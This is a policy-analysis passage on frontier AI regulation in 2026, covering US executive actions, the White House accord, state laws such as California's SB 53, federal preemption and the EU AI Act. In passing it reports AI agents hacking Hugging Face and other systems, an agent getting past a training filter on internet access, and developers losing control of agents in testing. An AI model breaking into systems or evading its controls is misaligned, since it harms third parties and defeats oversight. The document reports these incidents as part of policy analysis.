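For most of 2026, the US government preferred to ask developers to cooperate. On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models it should cover, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers could then give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release.

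The US executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

The export order made this arrangement less voluntary than its terms suggest. At a congressional hearing in July, a Democratic member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the June order's process. A developer that skips the review therefore risks losing its foreign customers. According to Gold, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become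 standard practice.

Washington does use its powers, but case by case, through private letters and requests, which makes their effect hard to predict or measure. Kessler told the hearing that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to. Three months after the June executive order, the review framework was still secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it. They worried that sharing it only with the largest companies would give those companies an advantage.

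### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but is not among the signatories listed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026).

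The companies promised four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes in some detail:

- Technical controls will monitor what models can do during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
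- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

These commitments are sensible, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and no law requires companies to follow it. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree to a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor or a narrow set of tests and still claim to have kept its promise.

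The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce audits indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one. Proving that an audit had been too easy would be much harder.

The accord's direct influence is probably small for another reason. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. According to Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), seven American companies made similar commitments to Joe Biden in 2023, including security tests before release and some outside oversight, and those also didn't specify who would do the audits. Showing that the 2026 accord made a difference would require finding a developer that added a control, hired an auditor or delayed a model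 because of it.

The accord could still matter as a first draft of a law. Its signatories agreed that it may "over time" make sense to put the steps into laws and regulations, which would make it awkward for them to oppose a bill with the same contents. But politicians who oppose regulation can now cite the accord as a reason to wait.

### What the federal government did next

On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. After its first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said the group had agreed on a way to make sure the companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He didn't describe a penalty for companies that don't comply.

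Clayton has gone further on incidents, saying on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." By his account, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, which suggests that officials don't always wait for a statute before giving a developer instructions.

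The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. That could give the government information that voluntary testing doesn't provide. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. He is a vice chair of the task force, so it may favour tougher use of existing liability law over new rules for training and release.

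Congress has moved more slowly. In June, legislators from both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws (Pillsbury, 2026). The draft has no legal effect, and at the end of October the administration was still rejecting calls for sweeping federal legislation. By then, neither Congress nor the White House had imposed a binding general duty on developers to test frontier models or report incidents. The Democratic gains in November make a bill more likely, but a presidential veto would remain a serious obstacle.

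### Who decided to pause training?

While the president was promising never to "stifle" AI, some developers were slowing down. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model.

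There is no good public evidence that a government asked for any of these pauses. OpenAI cited its own agents' behaviour as the reason, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. Trump said publicly that week that the government would not support restrictions.

A government could still have asked for the pauses privately. The order to Anthropic was a private letter, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic announced it. Governments might also have influenced the pauses less directly. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and a company in that position has good reason to look careful. Fear of lawsuits, regulators or angry customers could have contributed.

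Still, the pauses are evidence against the idea that the American government decides the outcome. Developers made larger changes to their training on their own initiative than any government is known to have ordered that year. But they can reverse these changes whenever they like, and a voluntary pause at one company does not restrain its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the concerns about runaway AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The best argument for the importance of the United States remains that a federal law could bind all the American companies at once.

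### Could decide, and likely to change

Even if all of this is true, US federal policy is not necessarily the best place to work, because extra work may do little to change a very important decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a federal law requiring outside tests has an 80% chance of being pivotal, and a campaign raises its chance of passing from 4% to 4.5%. The campaign then adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance that developers do the tests. If a regulator in another country has only a 20% chance of being pivotal, but a similar effort makes it five points more likely to act, that effort adds a full point. But if an incident or an election changes the mood in Washington, and the same federal campaign now raises the law's chance of passing by three points, the campaign adds 2.4 points. This is why the answer for the United States can change within months.

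The June executive order suggests that federal policy can depend on very few people. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the version he signed in June "scaled-back", while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical". Sacks may have weakened the policy if BGR's description is right, but he mostly delayed it by twelve days if Lennett's is.

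Either way, one person with access to the president seems to have had more effect than most organisations could hope to have. An ordinary policy researcher would have found it very hard to influence the same decision. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that even people in the industry were unsure who was making the decisions about Anthropic in June.

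The task force may be easier to reach. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said it would consult public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. It has a deadline, and its chairman is already considering mandatory incident reports, so somebody who can draft a workable reporting rule might have an effect before February. But Sacks now leads the presidential council that is preparing the task force's study of AI risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. And if Clayton already intends to recommend reporting, drafting a rule would mostly affect the details, such as which incidents count and how soon a company must report them.

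## Can American states set the rules for frontier developers?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's law came into force first, and OpenAI is based in the state. Most major AI companies operate there, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* These companies are therefore subject to California law as well as federal law.

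### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

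METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) set out what a company above both lines has to do:

1. It publishes a "frontier AI framework" on its website, explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and works with outside evaluators. It must follow this framework and review it every year.
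2. When it releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an old one, it publishes a report on the risks it assessed and what it found.
3. Every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
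5. It gives employees who work on risk an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and it may not punish them for going to the attorney general or federal authorities.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It covers such risks when they arise from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and other serious crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, or from systems that escape their developers' control.

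SB 53 lets each developer decide what to promise in its framework instead of setting a safety standard for models. The state can then fine the developer for breaking a promise. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, including for missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, although employees can sue over retaliation.

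### Does any model meet the threshold?

Brookings says that no current model meets the threshold, and that it is several orders of magnitude above today's training runs. This was already wrong when Newsom signed the law. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The estimate is uncertain because developers rarely publish these numbers, but it would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold.

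Brookings also says that the law already covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. High revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the law, so both claims could be true only if each of those companies had started a much larger training run than any it had finished. OpenAI, at least, seems to accept that the law covers it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, the company replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

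Some critics worry that companies will train models just below the threshold or arrange their business to stay under the revenue line. The revenue line probably leaves the bigger gap, because a new lab with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

### What New York and Illinois add

According to METR, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies and risks as SB 53. New York requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, while Illinois adds a yearly audit. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how a developer can meet binding duties in the AI Act.

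| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; AI Office enforcement since August 2026 |
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, with exceptions |
| Revenue test for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
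| Safety framework | Public | Public, with more detail | Public | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Annual audit of procedures | Outside evaluators test most new frontier models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

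All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. For other incidents, New York's shorter deadline could matter. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A report within 72 hours might let officials warn other possible targets, while one after 15 days would mostly help investigators.

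According to METR, the Illinois audit checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings, but the developer chooses and pays it. Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to release a redacted version along with a summary, which at least lets outsiders see where the auditor found that the developer had broken its own rules.

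Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also deal with outside checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could make it easier to spot auditors who are unqualified or have a conflict of interest. On its own, though, it would add little to SB 53, because a developer with no duty to hire an auditor can ignore it.

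The EU's rules go further than the state laws in most respects. They apply to models trained with a tenth as much computation, and the Code covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws don't, and recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. But the state laws require developers to make more public. A developer can send its European framework privately to the AI Office, whereas anyone can look up what it has promised under SB 53 and compare that with what it does.

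### How a state law becomes a national one

A frontier developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Its framework describes how it tests that model and protects the weights, so writing a different one for Texas would make little sense. Brookings therefore argues that SB 53 is in effect a national standard, and compares it to California's privacy law. A company could escape SB 53's reach over its sales only by no longer selling in California, which no large developer is likely to do.

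Some parts of the law don't carry over to other states. Its special whistleblower protections cover employees based in California, and incident reports go to a California office, so officials in other states may not see them. A state law also can't substitute for federal control over exports or classified testing.

Other states can extend the rule by copying it. *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 has already inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The matching compute threshold, revenue test and list of risks are good evidence of this. But New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The current version's penalties are close to California's, so following California may have weakened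 New York's law, unless New York would have cut the penalties anyway.

The clearest sign of copying is a 269-page draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft uses the $500 million revenue test, the term "frontier AI framework" and the same definition of catastrophe, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours also match.

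Brookings notes that the 10^26 threshold in these laws mirrors Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so California borrowed that part from the federal government. But the federal draft's matching revenue test, casualty figure, damage figure and deadlines are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The draft would also have gone beyond California's law by requiring an audit every six months and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year, nearly seven times the current budget, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body.

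When states copy each other's laws, each law matters less on its own. Once New York also requires a published framework, California could repeal its requirement and most developers would still have to publish one. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from having 15 days to report it to California. But California's SB 53 still had influence if the other laws exist partly because of it.

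### Enforcement so far

In its February complaint, the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 makes such conduct punishable, but a private group can't bring a case under the law, and the allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK, the suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Both claims rest on general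 law that long predates SB 53.

SB 53's reporting duty may not fit the attack well. Most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported deaths or injuries at Hugging Face. The duty also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the July agents did this in the sense the law intends.

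The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint, each defendant would owe about $200,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading safety claim. The court order Bonta wants is probably more important than the fines, because it would impose safety measures that SB 53 leaves to the developer. It would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

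During the state's investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. That count comes from the company's own reports, and the incidents are not confirmed attacks. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered some of its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

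### Small fines and self-written promises

A $1 million fine is small for the companies that SB 53 covers. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 maximum fines under SB 53. Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The White House accord, by contrast, has no fines. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from the attorney general would probably worry a large developer more than either state's fines.

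The law's reliance on companies' own frameworks is a more serious weakness. A developer that promises to delay any model with a particular dangerous skill takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, so the law gives company lawyers a reason to weaken the framework. Auditors can't fix this if their job is to compare the company's conduct with that framework.

Lobbying is one reason SB 53 is so light. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill under pressure from the technology industry and gave up some safety and liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed the final version, which Brookings notes largely matched what the company already did. The law may therefore have changed company frameworks less than its text suggests, although making an existing promise enforceable can still stop a company from quietly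 dropping it.

California also has a financial reason to be careful about regulating AI developers. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's suit is some evidence that the state will act against a company it depends on.

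Supporters of SB 53 don't claim that it solves the whole problem. Ziosi describes its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the government develops the means to check them and learns what stricter rules should contain. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that might be expected to dislike state regulation, agrees in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. Verification still needs work, and Ziosi wants California to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

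### The fight over federal preemption

Congress can override all of these laws. This is called federal preemption, and its supporters have tried to achieve it several times since 2025.

The first attempt at federal preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in the 2025 budget bill. It would have taken funding away from states that enforced such rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Supporters next tried to put preemption into the yearly defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and that attempt failed too.

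Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force can argue that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that the task force can't cancel a state law on its own, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

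But lawsuits can have an effect without a ruling. In April 2026, xAI challenged a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. It isn't clear how much the case contributed to the law's replacement.

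One of xAI's arguments could also threaten SB 53. Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state because its law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. A state law's national reach appeals to its supporters but also exposes it to this kind of challenge.

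In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but replaced them with federal duties much like California's. Labour unions and consumer groups still objected because they worried that states would lose the freedom to respond to new harms.

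A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

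The November elections changed what the bill was likely to do. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Trahan began to rewrite it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would set a federal "floor", overriding only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not signed on. The earlier approach was closer to a "ceiling", which would override stricter state laws too.

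For example, suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Under a ceiling, New York would lose its 72-hour rule. Under a floor, New York could keep that rule, but the federal deadline would override a state's 30-day rule. A state law that required faster reports but weaker audits would be harder to judge, and the bill would need to specify who decides whether such a law is stricter overall.

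If Congress copies California's definitions and then overrides its law, SB 53 would disappear, but much of its content would bind developers nationwide. The states would lose the chance to improve on it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objected to the three-year freeze on these grounds, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia plans to bring back his own bill, which would require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of frontier AI laws.

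Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued at the same event on 1 December that companies need one standard for all 50 states. This is a fair concern about AI rules in general, since states can define the same product differently. The argument is less persuasive for frontier safety laws because the three that exist are so alike.

Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. A federal floor would need either Trump's signature or a veto override, for which the Democrats don't have enough votes. Trump has spent a year trying to restrict state laws. If he and Congress can't agree, the state laws will stay in force unless the courts strike them down. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments.

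## Do EU rules change what frontier developers do elsewhere?

European officials hope their AI Act will set a standard beyond Europe, much as California's SB 53 does beyond California. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls it the Brussels effect when the EU sets demanding rules for its own market and standards rise in other markets too.

The Brussels effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide, and de jure when other legislatures copy them. Privacy law is the usual example of both. Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, notes that many websites worldwide adopted the EU's cookie consent requests instead of building a separate process for Europeans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writes that the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), inspired laws in California and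 Brazil.

An EU law has a Brussels effect when it changes what companies do outside the EU. The AI Act would have one if it changed what OpenAI does for its customers in Japan. The Act already binds OpenAI when it sells a model in France, but binding a foreign company isn't enough to count as a Brussels effect.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects the Brussels effect where a large market has a capable regulator, strict rules and customers who cannot easily move, and where splitting a product by market would be costly for a company. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) builds on her list and applies it to AI in general. Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

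The EU has about 450 million consumers, whom no frontier developer would want to lose to a competitor. But a developer can delay its European launch. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* describes discussions about models Anthropic had not yet made available in Europe. A company that launches in the United States first gives up only a few months of European sales. The EU also loses much of its leverage over a model if Europeans can't buy it. When the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, could do little except protest that Europe was not a "security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

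Siegmann and Anderljung count regulatory capacity as a European strength because well-drafted rules are easier to enforce and comply with. They add that customers may treat EU compliance as a sign of quality. But checking a frontier model takes different skills from drafting a rule, and although the AI Office has strong powers, its safety unit has only about 40 people. Virkkunen has said the models are getting harder to evaluate, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

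A rule can change conduct abroad only if it goes beyond what developers already do. The EU asks for more than the American states on outside testing and manipulation, but less on publication. So if a developer publishes its full safety framework, California's law is more likely to be the cause than the EU's rules.

Bradford calls the condition about customers inelasticity. A bank might escape a rule by moving its money to another country, but a company cannot move its European consumers. Frontier models fit this condition well because the Act's duties depend on selling in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid them by training in Texas or moving its headquarters to Singapore. Users can easily switch between models, as Crum points out, but every competitor that sells in Europe has the same duties. The condition fails for a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, because that model has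 no European customers.

Siegmann and Anderljung also argue that if compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful, and Europeans respond by buying much less of it, the market shrinks and companies have less reason to stay.

The remaining condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that splitting the product between markets costs too much. Researchers disagree most about this condition, and whether it holds varies from one duty to another.

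### The duties and the Code

The AI Act places basic duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the company must document its model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

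The Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold covers the frontier developers. They must evaluate their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the buildings that house them, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that releases a model under an open licence can skip some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

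The Act sets out these duties briefly. The voluntary Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 gives more detail on how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices for the most advanced models.

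The Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code of practice includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act still applies to both companies, but each must show in some other way that it meets the obligations covered by the parts of the code it didn't sign.

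Refusing to sign may still affect what the Commission can expect of a company. While Anthropic's cybersecurity models were unavailable in Europe, a Commission spokesman said that signatories must assess and reduce risks even from services they may not offer in the EU, RTÉ reports. If that reading is right, signatories' commitments go beyond rules about sales and cover even models that no European can buy.

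The Code for general-purpose models is separate from the code on labelling AI-generated content, though the two are easy to confuse. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by August 2026, but signing it is not evidence of how a developer tests a frontier model.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not its duties for general-purpose models.

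| Rules | They apply from | Maximum fine (the higher amount) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosure of chatbots and labels for AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
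| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that older models get extra time. The extra time matters less each month because developers often replace their leading models. The Omnibus added the ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it together.

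### What researchers expected

In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal and ChatGPT had not been released, Siegmann and Anderljung thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. Their most confident forecasts concerned high-risk systems, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management software outside the EU too. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more local.

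Because of the Omnibus, nobody can test those forecasts before December 2027. The paper was more tentative about general-purpose models. It said that "foundation models", an older name for much the same thing, might also see an effect, and that legislators might add specific duties for them. Legislators did add them, so the part of the Act that now matters most for frontier developers was not in the Commission's original proposal.

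Siegmann and Anderljung also judged a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. That still holds for Congress, but their reasoning overlooked influence without new legislation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a private letter to remove two models from Europe. Their brief remark that California's AI rules might shape federal law was more accurate, since the bipartisan federal draft of the same month copied much of SB 53.

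Engler's forecast, also from 2022, was narrower. He divided the law into parts and asked of each how a company would actually comply:

- Products such as medical devices and industrial robots come off a production line, so a maker that has to meet EU rules will often build everything to the same standard. But foreign companies and international standards bodies help to write the standards, which means that the EU would not be setting them alone.
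- A platform such as LinkedIn runs its algorithms on one worldwide network of users and would find it very hard to treat Europeans separately. A firm that builds hiring software for individual clients could follow EU rules only for clients in Europe.
- A website would probably tell all its visitors that they are talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing. A phone app that already has national versions might tell only Europeans.

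General-purpose models are missing from Engler's list too, but his method still works for them. Like LinkedIn, a frontier developer serves the whole world with one trained model, but like the hiring-software firm, it can easily change the settings, terms and paperwork for a particular customer. His chatbot forecast only became testable in August 2026, when the disclosure duty began.

Crum, writing in August 2025, doubts that export is the right way to think about the Act. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem, don't know what works, and have no central rule-setter. Each tries something, watches the others, and copies what seems to succeed. On this view, the EU is one experimenter among many and revises its own rules as it learns from abroad.

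One of his reasons is that the Act consists largely of procedures. It requires companies to assess risks and document their choices but leaves many of the standards for later, so other countries have little to copy. The Code supports his point, since the Act provides for companies, academics and civil society groups to help work out what its duties mean. When the Commission sent its first questions to developers, it enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work, according to TVN24. The Commission is still explaining what a good evaluation looks like, so it doesn't yet have a finished standard to export. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more enthusiastic about the Code, but also values it for the lessons it offers other governments.

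Crum's other main reason has held up less well. He expected the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms, with many suppliers tailoring systems to particular uses, so they could easily treat Europe separately. That may be true of applications, but the Commission sent its safety questions to only about ten companies with the most advanced models, by Virkkunen's count. Crum also wrote that the Act does not mention existential threats from AI, but the Commission now lists loss of control among the risks that frontier developers must address, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

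Mutual learning and the Brussels effect can happen together. For example, developers might follow the Code in every country even if European officials took half its ideas from the developers' own safety policies. The EU's influence would then be limited to the other half.

### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

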